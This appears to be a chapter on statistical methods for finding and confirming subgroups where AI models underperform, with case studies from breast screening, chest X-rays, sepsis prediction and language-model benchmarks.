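If an evaluator tests 20 groups at the 5% level and the model is equally good for all of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The toolbox applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by 20, the next smallest with 5% divided by 19, and so on, so it detects at least as many real differences as Bonferroni.

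Running fewer tests reduces the correction needed. Comparing every pair among 32 groups would take 496 tests. Sutariya and Petersen need only 32 because they compare each group only with its complement, which they define as people who differ from it on every attribute. For women under 25, the complement is everyone aged 25 or over who is not a woman, so the comparison leaves out young men and older women.

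Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms about the model, but it also makes real failures in patient subgroups easier to miss. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is 10%, and the model's true error rate in a group of 50 people is 20%. A single test at the 5% level would flag the group if the model made 10 or more errors, which would happen 56% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the threshold rises to 13 errors, and the chance of catching the problem drops to 19%. So "no significant differences after correction" is weak evidence that a model is safe for small groups.

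### What counts as failing

Alternatively, the evaluator can require evidence that the model performs well enough in each group. In a noninferiority test, the evaluator sets a margin in advance and passes the model only if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of it. A claim that the model passes in *every* group then needs no correction for the number of groups, because a group that should fail has at most a 5% chance of passing, regardless of how many other groups are tested.

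Kelly and colleagues compared Google's system with the first human reader and allowed it to be up to 5 percentage points worse. Overall, the system found 54.1% of cancers and the reader found 43.7%. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later. The system failed the sensitivity test in two subgroups. Among women in the first tenth of a deprivation index, it found 7 points more cancers than the reader, but the interval ran from 10 points worse to 24 points better. Among women of mixed ethnicity, it found 5 points fewer, with an interval from 16 points worse to no difference. Both groups had few cancers, so a hospital can learn little from either result about how good the system is for these women.

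A boundary statement needs three possible verdicts for each group: pass, fail and "not established". If a hospital's limit is a 15% error rate and the model errs on 10% of 385 patients in a group, the confidence interval is about 7% to 13% and the group passes. A group fails if its whole interval is above 15%. If the model errs on 10% of only 50 patients, the interval is 4% to 21%. Because that range includes the limit, the verdict is "not established" and the group is left outside the domain of validity.

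The margin deserves as much scrutiny as the result, because five points off a sensitivity of 43.7% would mean missing more than a tenth of the cancers the reader finds. Oberije, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used a stricter, relative margin of 5%. Using 306,839 mammograms from three British centres, they simulated replacing the second human reader with a commercial system whenever the system agreed with the first reader. The cancer detection rate met this margin in every group by centre, age, breast density and ethnicity. Among White women, for example, it fell from 9.9 to 9.6 per 1,000. Several of the researchers worked for the system's makers, and the groups were broad, with only two categories each for age, density and ethnicity.

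The test compared the system's performance in each group with human readers' performance on the same group, and did not require equal results across groups. This is reasonable, since even the best possible predictor usually performs unequally. But a system can pass this test in a group where human readers also perform badly, so a hospital with an absolute standard has to check separately whether the system meets it.

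### Borrowing strength between groups

Evaluators often drop tiny groups or merge them into "other". A better statistical approach is to use results from related groups to help estimate how the model performs on each small one. If a model does badly for older patients and slightly worse for women than for men, evaluators can infer that it will probably do badly for older women, even if the test includes only six of them.

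Shrinkage pulls a small group's score towards the average. Suppose the average error rate is 10% and the true rates for different groups typically lie about 5 percentage points either side of it. The best weight for a group's own data is then roughly *n*/(*n* + 36), where *n* is the group's size and 36 is the variance of a single answer (0.09) divided by the variance between groups (0.0025). A group of 12 patients with 3 errors has a raw rate of 25% and a weight of a quarter, so its estimate becomes 13.75%. With 108 patients and the same raw rate, the weight would be three quarters and the estimate 21.25%.

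Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression predicts a score for each group instead of reporting a single average. It models a group's score as a base level plus effects for its race, age and gender, an effect for that exact combination, and effects for other features such as the group's average number of hospital visits. A penalty on the size of the effects (the lasso) pushes those with little support in the data to zero. Every group keeps its raw score if there is no penalty, and all groups get the same score if the penalty is very heavy. The evaluator chooses a penalty in between by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the regression on part of the data and checking it on the rest.

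Herlihy and colleagues tested this on records from 130 US hospitals, with a model that predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. They treated the values measured on 73,988 admissions as the true ones, then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 and estimated six measures for each of the 32 groups. Structured regression came much closer to the true values than raw scores did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two classical shrinkage methods did about as well, but the researchers knew of no standard way to put confidence intervals around those methods' estimates. The intervals from structured regression contained the true value about as often as they should, and were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A rival Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

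*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) starts from a similar sum of effects. It assumes that each kind of effect follows a bell curve around zero, and sets the width of each curve from the data. If scores vary a lot with age and little with sex, a small group's estimate moves mostly towards those of other groups of the same age. The method chooses the widths by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates how far a set of estimates is from the true values without knowing those values, so the evaluator doesn't need to set aside scarce data for tuning.

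SureMap can also use results from other customers of the same model, who need to share only their group averages and counts. Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data and tested it in 50 other states and territories by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, SureMap's average error was roughly half that of the raw group scores in a typical state, and it was lower in all but two states or territories. In a speech-recognition test with 20 artificial customers, SureMap cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every customer. The gains were less consistent with a single customer's data. SureMap was clearly more accurate than rival methods on hospital and census records but only matched an older shrinkage method on speech.

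These gains are averages, and shrinkage can make the estimate worse for a group that really is unusual. In the example above, if the 12 patients' true error rate is 25%, shrinkage has moved a correct estimate to 13.75%, and a hospital with a 15% limit would accept the model for them. Khodak and colleagues say that their method is biased towards showing less disparity and that users must also look at the intervals. Even intervals with the right average coverage across all groups may miss the true value more often for the few groups that differ most from the rest. The evaluation of SureMap also left out groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because their true values were too uncertain.

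*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) uses a simulation from educational testing to compare shrinkage towards one overall average with a method that adapts how much it borrows. When the groups were alike, overall shrinkage had an average error of 4.5 in groups of 11 to 30 people. When the groups truly differed, its error nearly doubled to 8.7, compared with 7.8 for the adaptive method. In groups of three or fewer, overall shrinkage did much better in both cases, although when the groups were alike this was largely because the simulation had placed the true values near the average.

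Pooling is therefore most useful for deciding where to collect more data, and for groups that evaluators have good reason to think resemble their neighbours. An evaluator who suspects that a group differs from its neighbours should publish the raw score and count next to the pooled estimate, and should not move the group inside the boundary based on pooling alone.

### Chest X-rays, before and after a change of site

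The best-known stratified results in medical imaging come from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on each of three public chest X-ray collections and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of ill patients whom the model labels as having no finding. If a hospital used such a model to prioritize patients, those patients would wait longest.

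In the largest single collection, from Boston, underdiagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people with Medicaid, the US public insurance for those on low incomes. Hispanic women were underdiagnosed more often than white women. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the models erred towards calling them healthy rather than making more errors of both kinds. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), by contrast, underdiagnosis was most common among men and patients over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that small numbers partly explain this, since the NIH test set had only 37 images labelled "no finding" from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only people with illnesses it is studying.

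Sutariya and Petersen later reproduced the racial gap on the Boston images but found no significant difference in AUROC, though with only 1,757 test images they could have missed a modest one. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, and the gap arose because the same threshold produced a different balance of errors in each. A hospital might reduce such a gap by adjusting thresholds, while fixing a gap in ranking would take a better model or better inputs. Newer models have gaps too. According to *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the underdiagnosis rate of a model trained on images and text differed by around 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

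Developers can often close such gaps on their own data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gaps stay closed when a model is used at another hospital. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston images, covering four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods. Some methods give more weight to neglected groups, and others remove information about group membership. Ordinary training left a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in how often the model missed an enlarged heart. The best methods closed it with little loss of AUROC, although narrowing such gaps often made calibration more unequal across groups.

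Yang and colleagues then ran the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher one elsewhere, but fairness was far less consistent. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. One model trained on images from California underdiagnosed men and women equally there. In Boston, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points.

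Choosing the model with the smallest gap between subgroups at the original site was therefore not the best way to get a small gap at other sites. Across 42 tests, models whose internal representations carried the least information about patients' demographics did better on average. A developer can use this finding to choose between models, but a hospital still needs its own breakdown because a stratified result applies only to the site where it was measured.

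### Crude and missing labels

Categories such as "Black" or "over 60" group together very different people, and race and ethnicity are partly social constructs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that the same person may report their race or ethnicity differently depending on age or circumstances. The labels may also have little to do with why a model fails. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) argues that performance differences between the sexes on chest X-rays often come from something correlated with sex, such as the tubes and lines visible in the image.

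One reply is to also break results down by observable properties. Bissoto and colleagues tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on 22,281 X-rays. Its accuracy was 88% for men and 87% for women, but only 81% for patients with a body mass index above 40. It found 59% of enlarged hearts when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, a view that magnifies the heart and makes enlargement harder to judge. The race labels were informative too, as the model found 60% of enlarged hearts in Black patients and 43% in white patients, with more false alarms in Black patients.

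A crude label can also show who is harmed without explaining why. Insurance type is an imperfect stand-in for income, but grouping patients by it showed that those on Medicaid were at higher risk of a false all-clear. Evaluators can then test whether other features account for the gap. Herlihy and colleagues did this for the diabetes model. They first fitted the group scores using clinical features alone, then added race, age and gender. The additions improved the fit for accuracy and false alarms, so the chosen clinical features did not fully explain the group differences in those two measures.

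Missing labels are harder to deal with. Only two of the six X-ray collections used by Yang and colleagues record race. In the study by Oberije and colleagues, ethnicity was missing for 48.6% of cases, mainly because they used ethnicity data from only one of the three centres. They also tested Asian, Black, mixed and other women together as "Non-White", so the average could have hidden a poor result for one of these groups. People without a label may also differ from the rest, but an evaluator can at least score them as a separate group. When Warren and colleagues did this, sensitivity among women of unspecified ethnicity was 6 points lower with the AI system than with two human readers. This group had only 83 cancers, so the interval was wide, from 13 points lower to 1 point higher.

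Better records would not remove the problem entirely. Bissoto and colleagues used X-rays with more than 80 recorded attributes, yet an algorithm that groups similar images still found large differences in model performance between groups of patients that none of those attributes explained.

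## Searching for weak subgroups nobody named

A stratified test can score only the groups that someone has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, use the term hidden stratification for data in which one label covers several distinct kinds of case. One of their examples is a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.87. In 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set, the X-ray showed a chest drain, the usual treatment, already in place. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. The network had apparently learned to look for the drain, so it did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The dataset did not record which patients were untreated.

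Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In the first, a radiologist labels every relevant type of case in the test set. For hip fractures, this revealed a sensitivity of 90% for subtle fractures, against 98% overall, but it works only for types the radiologist thinks of. In the second, a radiologist reads through the model's mistakes and looks for something they share, which is how the missing drains were discovered. In the third, an algorithm sorts the images into clusters using the network's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes from an image just before giving an answer). In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest, so a person comparing the two would probably have noticed the difference. On X-rays of limbs, the same method barely separated the types of case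 that a radiologist had already identified.

Labelling cases and reading through mistakes take up a lot of specialists' time, and most later work has tried to automate the search.

### Trying every combination

When the data are a table with named columns, a program can search for weak subgroups by trying combinations of column values. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which starts with single values such as "married" and then moves on to pairs, triples and so on. For each subgroup, or slice, it compares the model's average loss inside the slice with the average for everyone else and divides the difference by the typical spread of individual losses to get an effect size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The program reports slices that exceed a chosen effect size and pass a significance test,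 starting with the shortest descriptions and the largest groups.

Chung and colleagues ran Slice Finder on census records of 30,000 people, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The top slice, married people, made up nearly half the data and had an effect size of 0.58. Slice Finder does not add conditions to a slice it has already reported, so it would never list married people over 60, however badly the model did on them. An evaluator looking for the worst-served group would have to search again among married people.

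The number of combinations grows so fast that a program has to skip most of them. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this for AUROC by calculating the lowest score that any narrower version of a group could have. If that score is not low enough for the list of worst groups, the program skips all the narrower versions. On its own, this bound rules out almost nothing, because any group in which the model ranks one sick person below one healthy person contains that pair, whose AUROC is 0. *SubROC* therefore lets the user weight the scores by the group's size and its balance of sick and healthy people.

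### Weak by chance

A search over thousands of slices will find some that look weak even if the model is equally good for everybody. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of the time for every kind of patient, and a program scores it on 1,000 slices of 50 patients each. By chance alone, about 25 slices will show an error rate of 20% or more, and the worst will show about 26%. Each will have a plausible description, such as "women over 70 with asthma".

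The remedy is to freeze the descriptions and score the model again on patients not used in the search. The 25 slices would then fall back to about 10% on average, and fewer than one would be expected to reach 20% again. Retesting also allows a milder correction for multiple testing, because the evaluator is now testing 25 hypotheses instead of 1,000. But with only 50 new patients, it often discards a slice that really is weak.

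Slice Finder uses a multiple-testing correction called α-investing, which starts with an allowance for false alarms, uses up some of it on each test and adds to it with each discovery. The correction works when the number of tests isn't known in advance, but Slice Finder discards slices with small observed effects before it tests the rest on the same data, and the correction doesn't account for the discarded slices. This hardly matters for slices with thousands of people, where chance rarely produces a large effect, but it matters more for small slices, where chance does so more often. When Chung and colleagues ran a decision-tree version of the search without significance tests, two of its top five census slices contained five and seven people.

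Siegl and colleagues split the data into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for subgroups, testing significance and measuring the final result. A candidate subgroup passes only if its AUROC is unusually low compared with those of 1,000 random groups with the same numbers of positive and negative cases. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) takes a similar precaution with slices that have no verbal description, freezing the membership rule before evaluating it on untouched data. Each split leaves fewer people for the search, which is a drawback when the groups of interest are rare.

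### Starting from the worst-served patients

AFISP avoids trying every combination by working backwards from the worst-case subset, the share of the data with the highest expected loss. Subbaswamy and colleagues applied it to a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate and need intensive care. They built the model themselves to imitate an alert system used at 19 American hospitals, so their results do not describe the original system. They trained it on data from one hospital and evaluated it on 60,998 patient encounters from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Subgroups could depend on 91 features, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex, hospital size and how the patient was admitted.

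The model's AUROC was 0.986 overall and 0.919 in the worst-served 5% of the data. As a minimum standard, the researchers took the 0.944 that a simpler model achieved, and the largest worst-case subset that fell below it was about 10% of the data. They then trained a second model to tell the patients in this subset from all the others. This model consists of short rules, such as "has sepsis and anaemia", taken from a large collection of decision trees, and it keeps only rules that recur in enough of the trees. Each rule describes a candidate subgroup. After filtering the candidates by effect size and statistical significance, the researchers had 13, including these:

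| Subgroup | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78 to 0.84) |
| Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79 to 0.87) |
| Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |
| Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90 to 0.95) |
| Transferred from a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92 to 0.94) |

Nine of the 13 descriptions combine two features, so a breakdown by one feature at a time would have missed them.

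Subbaswamy and colleagues found these subgroups and tested them on the same 60,998 encounters. They corrected for the number of rules they tested, but not for having picked the rules from the patients the model served worst, so the true AUROCs are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. The *p*-values also look too small. The researchers report a *p*-value below 0.0001 for every subgroup, yet the interval for lung disease without infection includes the 0.944 limit, and an ordinary test would not give so small a *p*-value in that case. They may have treated 100 resampled scores as if they were 100 independent measurements. The four worst subgroups have intervals that end at 0.88 or lower, so they would very likely still fall below the limit in a test on new patients, but the subgroups just under the limit might not.

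Part of the gap may also come from the patients themselves. People with sepsis are all seriously ill, so ranking them by risk is harder than distinguishing them from people admitted for a minor operation. Even the best possible predictor would probably have a lower AUROC among patients with sepsis.

The researchers tested whether more data would help patients with both anaemia and lung disease by adding patients from this subgroup to the otherwise unchanged training data and retraining the model. With 2,000 examples, its AUROC for the subgroup rose to about the level of many of the other 12, so at least some of the gap was correctable. Its overall AUROC also improved. However, the extra patients came from the other four hospitals, which were not in the original training data but supplied part of the test data. The model may have improved because it learned about those hospitals rather than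 this combination of illnesses. Adding the same number of patients from those hospitals *without* the two conditions would have helped to separate these explanations.

For comparison, the researchers ran Slice Finder on the same encounters. It searched all 34,716 slices defined by one or two features and flagged 748, including all 13 that AFISP had found. Most of the 748 closely resembled at least one of the 13, so a reviewer could read AFISP's much shorter list and still see most of the same subgroups. Even the shorter list is repetitive, with eight of the 13 descriptions mentioning lung disease or respiratory failure.

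Researchers cannot tell from real data which method misses more, because nobody knows the full set of weak subgroups. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 cases with ten yes-or-no features and planted a weak subgroup by randomly flipping half the labels among cases with a certain pair of values. Over 50 repetitions, Slice Finder recovered the planted subgroup 94.6% of the time and AFISP 83.4%. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.073), but Slice Finder searches exhaustively, so it ought to find more. However, its running time grew much faster than AFISP's when the researchers raised the number of features from 25 to 5,000. The planted subgroup was easy to find because it made up a quarter of the data and the model could do no better than guess on it. The smallest real subgroup contained only one patient in 200, and both methods would presumably miss subgroups that small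 more often.

### Grouping images that look alike

Images have no columns of attributes to combine into subgroups. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead uses networks such as CLIP, which represent images and phrases as points in the same space, so that a photo of a bird lies near the words "a photo of a bird". It groups images that lie close together and on which the tested model makes similar predictions and mistakes, then gives the phrase nearest to each group as a suggested description.

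To measure how often this works, the researchers set up 1,235 tests on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each test contained a slice on which the model was known to do badly. The cause was either that such cases were rare in training, that the model had learned a misleading correlation, or that many labels were wrong. Domino found the slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden weaknesses.

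The search can still find weak groups that the available labels miss. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) simplified Domino so that it can assign new patients to groups before anyone knows their diagnosis. They formed 15 groups on one set of 22,263 chest X-rays and measured a model's accuracy in each on a separate set of 22,281. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some, and no breakdown by recorded attributes revealed groups that weak. Measuring accuracy on separate images makes the result much less open to the objection about chance.

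The result on skin lesions is harder to interpret. The method found a group of 738 lesions on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Just 17 were malignant, so the classifier must have called nearly all the harmless ones malignant. The algorithm groups cases partly by the model's own predictions, and when a cancer is very rare, most positive predictions are false. A group of mostly positive predictions will therefore have low accuracy whatever the lesions look like. The result could give a doctor reason to distrust the classifier's positive predictions, but it may not identify a particular kind of patient.

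Later papers question whether clustering relies on the right information. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences in how a scanner records an image. If that variation causes the errors, the affected images may not end up near each other, and clustering will miss them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) objects to taking descriptions from an outside network like CLIP, because those descriptions may not match why the tested model fails. It instead searches within models that predict through concepts people can name, so it does not help a hospital that has bought another kind of model.

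### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A boundary statement needs a description that users can apply to new cases, but a cluster is just a set of images. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can write such a description. They showed 15 computer science students sets of images (slices) for a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. The slices came from Domino, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, or random samples of the model's mistakes. For each slice, the students saw 20 images and described a group on which they thought the model did badly, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers collected images that fitted each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general.

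By this standard, 73% of the descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random mistakes. But more than a quarter of the descriptions based on it were still wrong, and a company acting on those would collect data or restrict a product for no reason.

The students could not tell which of their descriptions to trust. Earlier researchers had often judged a slice by its coherence, meaning how many of its images fit a single description, but Johnson and colleagues found no significant association between a slice's coherence and whether its description was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of a slice's 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for the two algorithms overall. They suggest this is because an algorithm looking for errors may pick out the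 few photos of snowy streets that the model got wrong and leave out the many it got right. The slice then looks like clear evidence of a problem with snow. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from the two algorithms.

This was a small study of familiar objects, and radiologists looking at X-rays might do better or worse. The researchers also had to drop 44 of the 180 descriptions because they could not find at least 15 matching images for each. Some of those may have described rare groups, which evaluators most need to find. Even so, someone has to collect cases that fit a description, including ones the model got right, before it goes into a boundary statement.

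### Searches on language models, and by them

The questions in a language model benchmark rarely come with useful labels, so evaluators have to create some. *EvalTree* (2025) sorts a benchmark's questions into a tree of increasingly specific capabilities, each described in words, and identifies those on which the model scores significantly low. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) still relies on a human annotator, but reduces the number of judgments needed by selecting the errors whose subgroup is most uncertain. On several subgroups in a dataset of toxic comments, the method reached competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the available membership labels. People had already defined these subgroups, so the result does not show how well the method would find unknown ones.

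In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested how well such patterns hold up, using Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. They split each set of questions into a discovery half and a held-out half. To learn how large a gap chance could produce, they shuffled the labels for each property, such as "long question", among the discovery questions. To count, a property had to stand out from the shuffled versions and then show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on the held-out questions.

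The check confirmed a pattern in an artificial task where the model had to find a code by following links between tables. The error rate was 65% when the path took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one. The check confirmed no patterns in samples from two public benchmarks, although an exhaustive slice search on the same answers had found groups with error rates as high as 93%. In a related analysis, the gap for one property that had passed the first stage shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions.

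The high-error groups may still have been real. Repantis and colleagues tested individual properties, while the slice search had combined several, and they used small samples of 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of samples like these, their procedure confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap had to reach roughly 36 to 47 points, depending on the benchmark, for the procedure to confirm it in 80% of simulations. A search on a benchmark of this size finds many possible weak subgroups but can establish whether they are real in very few cases.

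Unlike a hospital, evaluators of a language model can generate new test cases whenever they like. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this to measure how often automated searches are wrong. The researchers had language models probe text and image generators for patterns, such as the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The searching models also judged what counted as a discovery. The researchers then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated that between 40% and 95% of the discoveries were false, depending on the search method.

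Reserving half of the queries to test each pattern properly lowered the share of false patterns to around the 10% target, but the searches found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with DISCO, a method that works like a series of bets. Each hypothesis starts with a one-dollar stake, and each batch of new queries multiplies the stake by an amount that depends on the evidence. If there is no pattern, the stake is not expected to grow, so a large stake is evidence of a real pattern. In DISCO's standard form, the model that chooses what to test next is given only a rough grade for each hypothesis, not the outputs, which prevents it from basing its choices on chance features of the data. DISCO found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. Most of these patterns concern a model's general behavior more than its errors,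 but the same tests would work for error rates.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) draws a related distinction between a failure case, which is one wrong answer, and a failure mode, which is a recurring pattern of wrong answers with a common cause. For AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, *ProbeAgent* (2026) has a language model explain why an attempt failed and then checks whether the same error appears in new tasks. But new tasks written by the same system may share its quirks. Madras and colleagues warn that a pattern may hold only for prompts written by their software.

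## External validation and silent trials in hospitals

An evaluator can find the subgroups on which a model performs poorly only if they are in the test data, which often comes from another hospital. Before installing a model, a hospital needs to know how well it will work with the hospital's own patients, scanners, laboratories and care practices. Developers usually offer an external validation, but the patients in it may be very different from the hospital's own. The hospital can also run a silent trial, in which the model processes live cases but the staff making decisions do not see its output.

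### A later time, another place, a different kind of care

Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospitals, and can reveal whether it has gone out of date. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes kidney injury models built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, came to overestimate risk even more in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. Its AUROC showed no steady decline, so an evaluator who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

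Geographic validation, which tests a model on patients from other hospitals or countries, can reveal that the model depends on the patients, equipment or record-keeping of the place where it was developed. But performance at one new site is a poor guide to performance at the next. Researchers tested a model of covid-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, and the expected range at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied far more. The number of deaths at a new site could range from 23% to 189% of the number predicted.

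Domain validation tests a model in a different care setting, such as a general hospital for a model developed at a specialist centre. In a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres, 26% of patients at cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere.

Most external validations change several things at once, which makes a fall in performance hard to explain. Across 104 models of heart disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. The new patients came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit similar people, and similar people are harder to rank by risk. Adjusting for this raised the median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the mix of patients. The rest had other causes, possibly including overfitting to the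 development data.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

More than half of US hospitals use patient-record software from Epic Systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Each hospital chooses the score at which the model alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on nearly 40,000 stays at their hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

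Epic and the Michigan team had measured performance differently. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Because the hospital, the years and the definition all changed together, the change of hospital cannot explain all of the drop in the score.

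Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They scored the model three times, with an alert threshold of 6 out of 100:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
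| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians also ordered tests or treatment for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so by the last row an alert was no more informative than picking patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and the model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. Much of its apparent skill came from data that reflected clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis.

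In a reply quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold does reduce false alarms, but it also makes the model miss more sepsis cases, and it cannot improve the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

A later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022 looked at why the model did better at some hospitals than others. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very ill, and that such models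 may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. Hospitals that treat a lot of cancer also tend to have sicker patients and more sepsis, so nine hospitals are too few to tell which factor matters most.

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, and each hospital group tunes it on its own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems:

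| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2 did better at every one. Version 2 also roughly matched Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, so the product generalised fairly well. But every site had tuned its copy, and the researchers could not determine how an untuned one would have done. Because each health system was running a slightly different model, the results show that Epic's procedure for building a model generalised, rather than any single model.

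The differences between sites are still large and follow the earlier pattern. Version 2 did worst at the two specialist centres, where sepsis was more common and more often began later in the hospital stay. Scores were not comparable across sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Even at Michigan's own threshold, 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

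The table omits patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour and had no blood count. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded scores from a patient's first hour when no blood count was available, because those scores were unreliable. The omitted patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A boundary statement for version 2 would also have to exclude these patients explicitly.

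According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 as of August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2.

### How often models lose accuracy when they move

Epic's other prediction tools have also had mixed results. Northwell Health researchers reviewed 22 external validations covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and no tool had an average AUROC above 0.79, according to TechTarget. These averages don't show whether a model got worse when it moved to a new site or was never very good.

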